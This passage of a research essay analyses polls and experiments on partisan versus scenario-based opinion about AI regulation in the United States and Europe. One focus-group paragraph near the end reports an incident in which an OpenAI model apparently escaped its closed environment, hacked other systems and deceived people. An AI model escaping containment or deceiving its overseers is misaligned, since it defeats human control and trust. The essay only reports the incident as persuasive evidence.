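| Restrict AI exports to adversaries | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 61% | 72% | −11 |
| Trust the United States to regulate AI effectively | Anderson and Bishop, March 2025 | 36% | 54% | −18 |

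Republicans supported required safety tests as often as Democrats did, although Trump prefers voluntary ones. This would be strong evidence against the partisan account if most Republicans knew Trump's view, but many have no clear picture of his AI policy, and a party cue can't influence people who haven't heard it. In *Trump and AI*, 42% of Republicans were unsure whether they approved of his handling of AI, while almost none were unsure about his performance as president.

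Some Republicans seem to have noticed Trump's position and declined to adopt it. In the same survey, 42% of Republicans said Trump prioritizes innovation over safety, but only 18% prioritized innovation themselves. So at least 24% of Republicans believed Trump had this priority but did not share it.

Republican voters are also lukewarm about the preemption their leaders want. Only 20% of Republicans in AIPI's survey would bar states from regulating AI, against 16% of Democrats. The most popular option in both parties was to let states act until Congress passes a federal law. This partly matches Trump's position, since he too wants Congress to pass such a law, but he also moved against state laws in the meantime with his December 2025 order.

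Republicans were more willing than Democrats to support rules on national security. A conservative who distrusts regulators may still trust people who guard secrets and control exports. The pattern also fits issue ownership, given the Republicans' reputation on defense.

### Where the gap opens

In June 2025, Pew found Republicans and Democrats equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. YouGov found a 24-point gap between the parties in September 2026, but it asked whether the risks were "very serious," and someone can be more concerned than excited without thinking so. AIPI asked a question closer to Pew's in June 2026 and found a 9-point gap, with 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans more concerned than excited. If the samples are comparable, the parties have moved somewhat apart on concern since 2025, and YouGov's stronger wording explains much of the rest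 of its gap.

The parties also weigh the drawbacks of caution differently. AP-NORC asked which goals should be important in the government's approach to AI. Keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation were about equally popular in both parties. But Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with countries like China, while Democrats were more likely to stress limiting environmental harm (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

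In a September 2026 Politico poll quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63% of respondents thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split over slowing down if that meant falling behind. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead over other countries. In the previous section's formula, many people accept a p well above zero but still oppose slowing down because they put C very high. The scenario account predicts this for people who fear China, but the partisan account could also explain it, because Trump has spent months telling his voters that a slowdown would help China.

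The polls give less support than one might expect to the idea that the parties' long-standing dispute over the size of government explains their remaining disagreement. When AIPI asked voters to choose between safety standards led by government and standards led by companies, 67% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans chose government. That 6-point gap is small for a question so central to conservative doctrine. The parties differ much more on limits on data centers, but environmental worries could explain that without any dispute about government.

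Trust in AI regulation depends heavily on which government a pollster mentions. In Pew's survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. About a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Respondents seem to be judging what each government is likely to do, or whether they like the people who run it, rather than applying a fixed opinion of regulators in general.

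The widest gaps appear when pollsters name politicians. In Annenberg's survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said that Kamala Harris, the Democrat whom Trump defeated in 2024, would have done better than Trump on AI regulation. That gap of 65 points was still the smallest among the eight issues in the survey; immigration, inflation and the economy had gaps of about 75 points. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy. Among Democrats, both figures were 4%.

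Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI yet. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen announced that Democrats had a significant advantage. AP-NORC's result is probably the best guide, because respondents could reject both parties, and 39% did. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on AI.

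### Beliefs about who wins and who loses

People's answers about regulation may depend on whom they expect AI to hurt. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians whether AI would help workers do their jobs or replace them, whether it would raise or lower wages, and whether it would make products cheaper and better. According to Magistro's *Mapping the Mindsets* (2026), YouGov collected the answers in November 2023, a year before Trump's second victory.

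The researchers sorted people by their answers using latent class analysis. This method assumes that the population contains a small number of hidden types and that each type has its own probability of giving each answer. Once a person's type is known, the method treats her answers as independent of one another. The probability of a particular set of answers is then

Σₖ πₖ × P(first answer | type k) × P(second answer | type k) × …

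where πₖ is the share of the population that belongs to type k, and the sum runs over all the types. A computer finds the shares and probabilities that make the real answers most likely. Researchers typically try two types, then three, and so on, until another type improves the fit too little to be worth the added complexity.

In a made-up example, half of respondents are pessimists and half are optimists. Among pessimists, 80% say that AI will replace workers and 70% say that wages will fall. Among optimists, 20% give each of these answers. The probability that a respondent is a pessimist and gives both answers is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the probability that she is an optimist and gives both is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02. A woman who gives both answers therefore has a probability of 0.28 ÷ 0.30, or about 93%, of being a pessimist. The calculation uses her beliefs about AI but not her party,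 so comparing type with party afterwards can provide new information.

Borwein and colleagues sorted people into four types. "Complementers" expect AI to make workers more capable, "Substituters" expect it to replace them, and "Uncertains" don't know. Magistro describes the fourth type, "Skeptics," as doubtful about AI's promised effects, while the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes them as people without decisive views.

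Substituters were more likely to support strict AI regulation, taxes on automation and limits on immigration. Complementers leaned toward measures that help people adjust, such as retraining and insurance against lost wages. This supports the scenario account, because people who expected AI to take jobs wanted rules that might slow it down. It's hard to see how loyalty to either American party would produce the Substituters' preferences, since limits on immigration are a Republican cause and new taxes on business are more often a Democratic one.

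But the types also correlated with how people voted. Borwein and colleagues conclude that beliefs about AI's winners and losers already divide voters along existing party lines and that politicians could easily exploit the division. Dolan (2026) adds in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that voters tend to adopt their chosen leaders' views on new technology. A single survey can't establish that, because a voter who believes AI takes jobs may have learned this from a politician, or she may have preferred that politician because she already feared for her job.

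Magistro plans four further surveys of 2,000 Americans each, spread over 18 months, to see whether the types grow or shrink and whether they still predict policy views. The surveys would be most useful if Magistro re-interviewed the same people. In the 2023 results, Republicans were the more worried party, which may no longer be true.

### How opinion moved

In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. By 2025, the figures were 50% and 51%. Trump's return to office may explain part of this reversal, particularly the 9-point fall in Republican concern between 2023 and 2025. But most of the rise in Democratic concern came earlier. It rose 15 points between 2021 and 2023, with a Democrat in the White House, and only another 5 points by 2025.

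Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI moved further. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence fell from 70% in 2024 to 61% in February 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. The gap reversed, from Republicans being 16 points more doubtful to Democrats being 13 points more doubtful.

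If one part of the gap depends on which party holds the presidency and the rest is a lasting difference between the parties, a rough calculation from these numbers puts the first part at 14.5 points and the second at 1.5 (14.5 + 1.5 = 16 and 14.5 − 1.5 = 13). On this reading, nearly all of the gap reverses when the presidency changes parties. But the calculation uses only two surveys, and some pair of values would fit any two results, so a survey under the next Democratic president would be a much better test.

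Jason Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, has followed opinion more closely than any large pollster. Starting on April 18, 2024, he asked eleven new American adults every day how far they agreed, on a scale from −3 to +3, with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" (Jones 2026, *Support for AI Development*). By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had answered. He recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so they are not a perfect cross-section of the country.

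Support was modest throughout, averaging 0.99 in the first thirty daily readings and 0.46 in the last thirty. Jones estimates that it rose until April 18, 2025, give or take a few weeks, and then fell at nearly one point a year. Republicans' average has been above Democrats' since December 2024, the month after Trump won the election and his party won both houses of Congress. Jones suggests that people may become more favorable to a powerful technology when their own party controls the government. He offers other guesses, including that AI's growing commercial success appealed to Republicans and that Elon Musk's association with it put Democrats off.

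Republicans and Democrats have also diverged in their views of AI companies. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of America's most visible companies, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Washington Times, 2026). Nvidia, Meta and X also had growing gaps in the same direction. A company's reputation is not the same as a view about regulating it, but a gap also opened in Pew's surveys over the same period. In 2024, the parties had almost equal doubts about whether companies would use AI responsibly. By 2026, 65% of Democrats had little or no confidence in them, compared with 53% of Republicans.

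### Loyalty, or a reasonable response to new policy

Partisanship may not fully explain these changes, because the government's AI policy also changed when Trump took office. His administration promoted the industry and reversed earlier federal oversight. Even if Ruth, the pharmacist, didn't care which party was in charge, she would have good reason to expect less from a testing rule when the officials who would enforce it say they don't want it.

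A majority of Republicans say that the government has done too little to regulate AI, yet Republicans' confidence in the government grew while it was doing less. These positions are compatible if different Republicans hold them. In Annenberg's survey, 47% of Republicans did not say that the government had done too little. In Pew's survey from the same weeks, at most 39% had confidence in it. Every confident Republican could therefore be someone who was satisfied with light regulation and thought "effective" regulation meant the kind that leaves companies alone. Neither poll's published party totals can confirm this.

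Jones's result fits this defense less well, because Republicans overtook Democrats in December 2024, when Joe Biden was still president and his policies were in force. People could have been looking ahead to Trump taking office in January. Jones's monthly figures also rest on about 330 people, divided between the parties, so the true crossing point could easily have been a month or two later. If it was December, voters responded to a new president before he had done anything in office.

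A new president does not replace the staff of AI companies, so if Democrats had only lost faith in federal regulators, their opinion of OpenAI or Nvidia needn't have changed much relative to that of Republicans. It did change, which suggests that feelings about Trump spread to companies that people associate with him. Anthropic's scores fit this explanation. Early in 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after it refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It was the only AI company in the Harris ranking whose scores hadn't shifted to the right, and its partisan gap was 1 point.

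Still, a voter could reach the same opinions by judging the companies' conduct. Someone who opposes mass surveillance has a reason to prefer Anthropic, whoever the president is. Lighter oversight also gives every AI company more room to behave badly, so a Democrat may trust them less.

Party probably affects whom people trust with AI. There is much less evidence that it affects which safety rules they want, since the gaps on testing and off switches were still tiny in June 2026, a year and a half after the election. Part of the movement also has little to do with party. Overall support for AI development has fallen since spring 2025, while demand for regulation has risen slightly. Jones found that support fell faster among younger people than older people, and that people explaining their answers increasingly mentioned water and electricity, in reaction to AI itself or to news about it.

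### Outside the United States

If party cues drive opinion on AI, their effect should depend on how a country's parties behave. Americans have two main parties with opposed leaders, one of whom often talks about AI. Many European voters choose among five or more parties, some of which have said little about AI.

European surveys show broad agreement but don't yet show much about party differences. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Increasing consensus AI requires careful management* describes a survey of 9,350 people in ten European countries and 4,000 in the United States in early 2023. On both continents, more people "totally agree" that AI needs careful management than about five years earlier. But a comparison between countries can't show whether left and right disagree within each one, and few people anywhere would disagree that AI needs careful management. Borwein and colleagues'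 sample included Canadians, who have more than two parties in their parliament, and beliefs about AI were still associated with how people voted.

Europe could provide a cleaner test than the United States has. The EU's main law on AI, the AI Act, applies in all member states, so a national election can put a new party in power while most of the rules stay the same. If supporters of the losing party then lost confidence in AI regulation, a change in the law probably wouldn't be the reason. National authorities enforce parts of the act, however, so researchers would have to check that enforcement hadn't changed. The Finnish research on welfare cuts suggests that European voters can follow their parties on issues that affect their own finances, so there is no strong reason to expect them to act differently on AI.

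### How firm the answers are

In AIPI's survey, support for a ban on more powerful AI depended heavily on the alternative offered. Voters preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe, to no regulation at all by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban. Campaigners on either side could therefore mislead people by quoting an accurate figure from this survey without mentioning the alternative.

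The same thing happened with local data centers. In a choice between a ban and data centers with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data center subject to safety standards and job protections. Many of these voters apparently wanted some kind of control and chose whichever form was available.

Support for federal oversight was more consistent. AIPI asked about it in eight ways, and between 59% and 78% of voters supported it each time. The lowest figure came from a question about national security testing and the highest from a choice between standards and no regulation, so the variation partly reflects different policies. The finding that 86% want an off switch is less reliable because respondents were agreeing with a statement, and people tend to agree with statements that sound sensible, especially when no drawbacks are mentioned.

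Real legislation has drawbacks, and the Politico poll suggests that opinion splits once a question mentions one. A Republican who supports testing in a survey might oppose a bill after hearing that it would delay American models by six months, and a Democrat might do the same on learning that it would override California's law. Strong feelings about AI are common (71% of voters in the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* had a negative view of its effect on society), but legislators can't tell from a strong dislike of AI which bill to support.

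A bill's popularity in polls also doesn't show how many votes are at stake. Navigator found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to make AI a priority, but that it still ranks behind inflation and the economy. A senator who votes against a popular AI testing bill may lose very few supporters if they care more about prices.

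## Experiments that vary who endorses or delivers a message

Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to support safety testing when pollsters didn't mention Trump's opinion. To test how a leader's position affects support, researchers keep a policy's description fixed and randomly vary the endorser's name. Others keep an argument fixed and change who delivers it, such as by attributing a warning about AI to a scientist or a journalist.

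### Trump's name on other issues

A Republican leader usually endorses conservative policies, so a conservative Republican who agrees could be following either the leader or the ideology. Trump made it easier to separate the two because he took both liberal and conservative positions on several issues while running for president. Barber and Pope (*Does Party Trump Ideology?*, 2018) used his real statements in an experiment on about 1,300 Americans. One group gave opinions on issues such as guns, immigration and health care with no mention of Trump. A second group first read his liberal statements, and a third read his conservative ones. For example, people in the liberal group read that Trump supported a minimum wage above $10 an hour and then said whether they did too (BYU News, *Does political party trump ideology?*).

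Many people moved toward whichever position they had just read that Trump supported. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics shifted the most. A committed conservative should dislike a higher minimum wage whoever proposes it, so Barber and Pope doubt that many of these people were conservatives in any strict sense. They conclude that group loyalty shapes opinion more than ideology does. But a voter who knows little about wages and thinks Trump understands business would also follow him in both directions, so although the experiment separates the effect of party from that of ideology, it can't show whether people followed Trump out of loyalty or because they trusted his judgment.

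Researchers could use the same design for AI. Trump has invited companies to let the government examine their models before release and has also dismissed warnings about AI, so researchers could truthfully quote him on either side. His cues might have less effect if voters cared more about AI. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* raises this possibility for policy issues in general and cites earlier research in which cues sometimes had little effect.

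In a survey for Politico in October 2025, the polling company Public First showed 2,051 adults pairs of imaginary bills and asked them to choose between them. According to Newsmax (2025), the descriptions listed only measurable effects, such as a change in taxes, jobs or grocery costs, and whether Trump, Republican lawmakers or Democrats supported or opposed each bill. Comparing many such choices lets a pollster estimate how large a tax increase would cancel out the appeal of an endorsement. The typical Trump voter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill that Trump backed, but only $27 for one that other Republicans backed without him. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump supporters willing to take tax hit for MAGA-endorsed policy, poll finds* (2025) reports that Trump's typical supporter would turn down a tax cut that he and his party opposed.

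People who had voted for Kamala Harris would accept $61 a month in extra taxes for a bill backed by Democrats, almost as much as the $65 Trump voters would accept for a bill backed by Trump. Newsmax misleadingly presented the results as a sign that Republicans are nearly twice as loyal as Democrats. It compared the $65 with $33, the tax cut Harris voters would need before they supported a bill backed by Trump.

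Public First's Seb Wride said the company removed the substance of the bills to separate support for a politician from support for the politician's arguments. But this also left the endorsement as the only clue to what else was in the bill. A Trump voter who reads that a bill costs $40 a month and that Trump backs it could reasonably assume the $40 would pay for something. Respondents also didn't have to pay these taxes, so the dollar figures are better for comparing endorsers than for predicting how much people would pay.

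An endorsement can also drive people away, as Fuller and colleagues found. Ma and Miles (2025) ran two experiments on an imaginary free trade agreement and found that support fell when a person's own party opposed the agreement or the other party supported it. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill could have this problem in both parties, since voters in each could take the other party's senator as a warning. *Causal Effects of a Trump Endorsement on Voter Preferences* offers suggestive evidence that a Trump endorsement might hurt a Republican in a general election. Republicans in that experiment gave more weight to an imaginary candidate's policies than to the endorsement. But when the candidate's policies were unusual for the party, the mention of Trump significantly changed how likely people in both parties were to vote for the candidate.

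### Arguments against a leader's position

People who follow a leader out of loyalty might also stop listening to arguments against the leader's position. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested this with 24 issues and 48 persuasive messages. In September 2021, they surveyed more than 5,000 people who had voted for their own party's candidate, Trump or Joe Biden. Each person answered questions on five of the issues, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* Before each question, people saw their leader's position, an argument against that position, both or neither. For example, some Republicans read that a 2014 Senate report had found waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence, and some of them also learned that Trump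 had endorsed such techniques.

A simple equation shows what the four versions make it possible to measure:

support = a + b × cue + c × argument + d × cue × argument

The cue and the argument each count as 1 if the person saw them and 0 otherwise. In a made-up example, Republicans who see neither rate waterboarding at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. Trump's endorsement alone raises this to 66, so b is 6, and the argument alone lowers it to 54, so c is −6. If people who see both give the argument its full weight, d is 0 and their rating is 60. If the cue makes them ignore the argument, d is 6 and their rating is 66.

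Tappin and colleagues found that leaders' positions moved opinion, as in earlier research, but that arguments were about as persuasive whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed. The pattern was consistent across issues, demographic groups and kinds of cue. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reproduced the main results, which also held up under several further checks. *Updating amidst Disagreement* describes an experiment in which partisans took the other party's opinion into account even after learning what their own party thought, provided that they rated policies on a continuous scale.

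The leaders in Tappin and colleagues' experiment were at an unusual disadvantage, however, because, as MIT Sloan (2023) notes, people saw their positions without the justifications and talking points that partisan media would normally supply. A Republican who hears Trump attack an AI bill on television will probably also hear that the bill helps China.

Even so, if AI works like these 24 issues, Celeste Maloy could persuade some Republican voters to support her AI safety outline after an attack from Trump, though she would start from a lower level of support. If the attack lowered support by 15 points and her best argument raised it by 5, she might lose the vote despite having evidence that her voters listen to reasons.

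### The missing test on AI rules

No experiment with published results appears to have changed only the party or leader behind an AI rule and measured support for the rule. Mitts and Raviv (2024) designed a similar experiment in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*. In a representative American survey, they randomly varied the content and source of media messages about AI, then measured support for regulation. The messages covered racial bias, job automation and the social effects of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Their summary does not report whether the content or the source mattered more.

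The Institute for Family Studies has collected half the data needed for another such experiment. In its survey of almost 6,200 people, published in January 2026, voters read real statements about AI without the speakers' names. Sixty percent of American voters agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man and installs a rich elite. Fewer agreed with statements by people from the technology industry: 38% with Sam Altman's on AI's benefits for science, 35% with David Sacks's on clearing away red tape, and 32% with Marc Andreessen's that developing AI is a moral obligation.

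Respondents didn't see who made each statement, so these differences come from the statements themselves, and few people would object to moral discernment. The survey therefore can't show whether Hawley's name would have attracted Republicans or put Democrats off. Researchers could test this by showing a second group the same statements with names attached. If Republicans agreed with Sacks more often when they knew he had advised Trump, his name or his connection to Trump would explain the increase.

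Trump publicly supported blocking state AI rules on November 18, 2025, according to Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Backs Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025). His statement was a real-world cue, but researchers could not randomize who heard it. Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports that five months earlier, 23% of his voters supported such a moratorium, 44% opposed it and 33% were unsure. Many of them therefore had no firm opinion that a cue would need to overcome.

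Trump's endorsement of preemption doesn't seem to have won over his voters in Republican states. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, which summarizes the January survey, reports that these voters were less likely to support candidates who favored preemption. This counts somewhat against the idea that his supporters adopt whatever position he takes. But the institute campaigns against preemption, its questions differed between the two surveys, and many respondents may not have known Trump's position. Several prominent Republican governors also opposed him, so loyal Republicans who followed the news were getting conflicting cues.

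### Messages about AI from different sources

The content of a message about AI's effect on the environment seems to matter much more than the messenger. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups read a short text, either a positive one about AI saving energy or a negative one about the electricity AI uses. Each text came from either a scientist or a news outlet. The fifth group read nothing.

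People then rated AI's environmental effect from −100 to 100. Those who had read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. A positive text raised the average by about 20 points, whether it came from a scientist or the news. A negative text lowered it by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from the news. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, and the messenger clearly affected only one, people's preference for a refrigerator with AI. With so many comparisons, one such result could easily be chance.

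Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less than these beliefs did. The negative texts lowered the environmental rating by 29.4 points but raised support for regulation by only 5.4 points on a scale of the same length. This is consistent with the scenario account if few people were near their threshold for wanting a rule. But the result suggests that changing a forecast is considerably easier than changing a policy position.

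The results on messengers provide little evidence about party cues, because the scientist and the journalist were not party leaders and neither was taking a side on a bill. A Republican might respond to both in the same way and still respond strongly to Trump.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) describes an experiment that named the parties as culprits rather than endorsers. In June 2024, the researchers recruited 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents through Prolific. Some read about Democratic candidates using AI to deceive voters, some about Republican candidates doing so, and the rest read nothing. Both Democrats and Republicans saw their own side's deception as a violation of campaign norms, although the researchers had expected people to excuse their own party.

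But they didn't think any less of the party. Jungherr and colleagues attribute this to partisan loyalty, which probably isn't the whole explanation, because independents didn't lower their opinion of either party and partisans didn't lower their opinion of the opposing one. People may have thought that a few paragraphs about some candidates were a poor reason to change their view of an entire party.

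Reading about the deception did make Democrats more willing to support a temporary halt to the development and use of powerful AI, whichever party they had read about. If they had cared mainly about attacking Republicans, a story about Republican deception should have had more effect than one about Democratic deception. A separate experiment with 1,985 people did not single out a party. In it, 38% of those who read about deceptive uses of AI supported the halt, compared with 29% of those who read nothing.

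Among respondents given no story about deception, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported the halt. Biden was president and Republicans were still more worried about AI than Democrats were, so even a drastic restriction on AI was not yet a Democratic position. An experiment today might turn out differently, since Sanders and Casar have endorsed a ban on superintelligence.

Distrust of a messenger seems to have mattered more in focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophic risks believable. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Tom, who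 thinks AI executives issue warnings whether or not the danger is real, would also be unconvinced.

For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of this, many were horrified, and the catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them. Tom could believe the incident happened without trusting Altman's judgment about the future.

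However, Engagious changed the messenger and the evidence at the same time. It also revised the script to acknowledge that the dangers sounded like science fiction, and dropped a weak argument that AI makes people dumber. Any of these changes could have caused the improvement. Focus groups are also too small to represent liberals or conservatives in general.

The July groups supported the specific policies in the script, such as testing by the Department of Energy and a way to shut AI down in a crisis, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives remained wary of "more regulation" in general because they mistrusted bureaucracy. If a testing bill sounds sensible, a campaign for it may not need to settle the argument about catastrophe or find a messenger whom conservatives trust on that subject.

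Another experiment, the registered trial *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang 2026), varies which part of their own identity people have in mind. The 600 to 800 participants first say what they expect from AI. Some then reflect on belonging to an economic group, others reflect on belonging to a cultural group, and the rest do neither. Everyone divides $100 among four organizations that deal with different effects of AI and answers questions about AI policy.

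Wang planned to finish collecting data on November 1, 2026, but the registration contains no results yet. Even with 800 people, the trial could miss a modest effect. It could reliably detect a difference in how the two identity groups respond only if that difference were at least about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary), which is a lot to expect from a brief exercise. The trial also doesn't prompt people to think about their party.

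### Loyalty, trust and lasting effects

Even a perfect experiment on an AI bill wouldn't show whether people followed Trump out of loyalty or because they trusted his judgment. Public First's prices give a small hint that expertise isn't the main reason, because his name was worth more than twice as much as those of the Republican lawmakers who write bills. But Trump voters might think he is a better judge of a bill than Congress.

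Researchers could test whether people follow Trump for advice or out of loyalty by giving some of them a full account of the bill and its likely effects. People who treat his position as advice should rely on it less once they have the details, while people who are loyal to him should adopt it anyway. Ryan McKay's results suggest that people use cues as advice, while Cohen's seem to fit loyalty better.

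An experiment can also underestimate a cue's effect, because people who already know Trump's position learn nothing when a researcher repeats it. Suppose that learning he opposes a testing bill lowers support for it by 20 points among Republicans who didn't already know. If half of Republicans already knew, the experiment will find an effect of only 10 points, even though his influence is no weaker. This is a reason to run the missing experiment soon, while many Republicans are still unsure about Trump's AI policy.

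Other features of surveys exaggerate the effect of a cue. Participants see the leader's name right before they answer, with no distractions and usually no one contradicting the leader. By the next week, they may have forgotten the bill. Attempts at persuasion outside a survey can have little effect, as the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found. AI did the persuading in that experiment, so the result may not apply to party leaders. The legislators' letters in Butler and Broockman's research often persuaded constituents, so cues can work outside a survey.

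Researchers could test whether a cue lasts by asking the same people about the AI bill again a month later, without mentioning Trump. If the difference had disappeared, a single statement from him would probably matter little, but a president who cares about a bill can keep repeating his position until the vote.

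## Experiments that vary the future people are told to expect

Other experiments vary the forecast people are given, without naming politicians. Researchers tell randomly chosen people that AI will take jobs, create better ones, or escape human control, then ask them which policies they want. Under the scenario account, positions on AI follow from the futures people expect, so people who accept a new forecast should at least sometimes want different rules.

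### Job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to be able to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The forecast date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on several policies.

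UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) found that people who read a forecast were, as a group, more concerned about technology causing unemployment than people who read none. But they were no more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for job retraining. Moving the forecast's date earlier generally changed neither their concern nor their policy views. Zhang reported a similar result in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022), whose subtitle states that the threat of automation does not change policy preferences.

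Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). This is plausible, but ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the question was about losing a job within the next decade, and it would be odd for a forecast about 2060 to raise that worry more than a forecast about 2026. The difference could also be chance, since one group's result can be statistically significant while another's just misses, even though the two groups barely differ.

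If people didn't believe the forecasts, the experiment is a weak test of the scenario account, because it barely shifted the expectation it was meant to change. Participants predicted that automation might come somewhat sooner, so they didn't dismiss the texts completely. But a short passage about unnamed experts is weak evidence compared with what people see at work every day.

Participants may also have believed the forecast but doubted the remedies. In the threshold formula, a higher chance of harm adds little support for a policy that someone expects to fail. A legal clerk who thinks AI will soon do her job and most other office jobs has little reason to want retraining for office work, and she may think a basic income would cost too much. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they didn't test beliefs about AI's economic trade-offs.

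The sample was also rather small for the purpose. Suppose that the four groups were equal in size, with 610 people each, and that opinion on a yes-or-no policy question was evenly split. The smallest difference between two groups that the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting is

2.8 × √(0.25/610 + 0.25/610) ≈ 0.08

or 8 percentage points. Pooling the three forecast groups lowers this to about 6.5 points. If the text convinced one reader in five, and a quarter of those readers then changed their minds about a policy, support would change by only 5 points. Menon and Zhang would probably have missed it.

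People would also read the 2026 forecast differently now. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* quotes Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Someone who already expects such job losses would learn less from Menon and Zhang's text, but would also find it easier to believe. Their result is good evidence about Americans in early 2024 but weaker evidence about them today.

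### Speeches about a better or worse future

A much larger experiment found that a description of the future can change what people want from government. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the four weeks before the 2024 American election. About 3,300 read no speech, and the others each read one of three short speeches by an invented politician with no name or party.

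In the optimistic speech, the politician said automation and AI would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised policies to promote them. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons," and promised to protect workers. In the balanced speech, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Participants had to answer questions about what they had read correctly before they could continue.

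Among people who read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic speech raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced speech by 4.0 points, while the optimistic speech lowered it by 2.6 points. Menon and Zhang could easily have missed effects of this size with their sample, so the two experiments conflict less than they appear to.

People also gave different reasons for their position depending on which speech they had read. Those who had read the pessimistic speech were 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses, and those who had read the optimistic speech were 8.3 points more likely to make a pro-market argument.

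The next table breaks down the change in demand for intervention, in percentage points, by country.

| Speech | United States | Germany | Italy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −5.7 | −2.4 | +0.4 | −2.6 |
| Balanced | +2.8 | +0.3 | +8.5 | +4.0 |
| Pessimistic | +6.3 | +2.7 | +10.8 | +6.7 |

The results seem less similar across the three countries than Battiston and colleagues describe. The pessimistic speech had four times as much effect in Italy as in Germany, a larger difference than chance would usually produce, and none of the German effects is statistically distinguishable from zero. The American results fit the scenario account best, because the optimistic and pessimistic speeches had effects of about the same size in opposite directions.

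Participants on the left, in the center and on the right did not differ significantly in their responses. This counts against the idea that people accept a forecast about AI only when it suits their ideology. But the speeches gave participants no party to side with, and AI was not yet a prominent issue for party leaders in any of the three countries.

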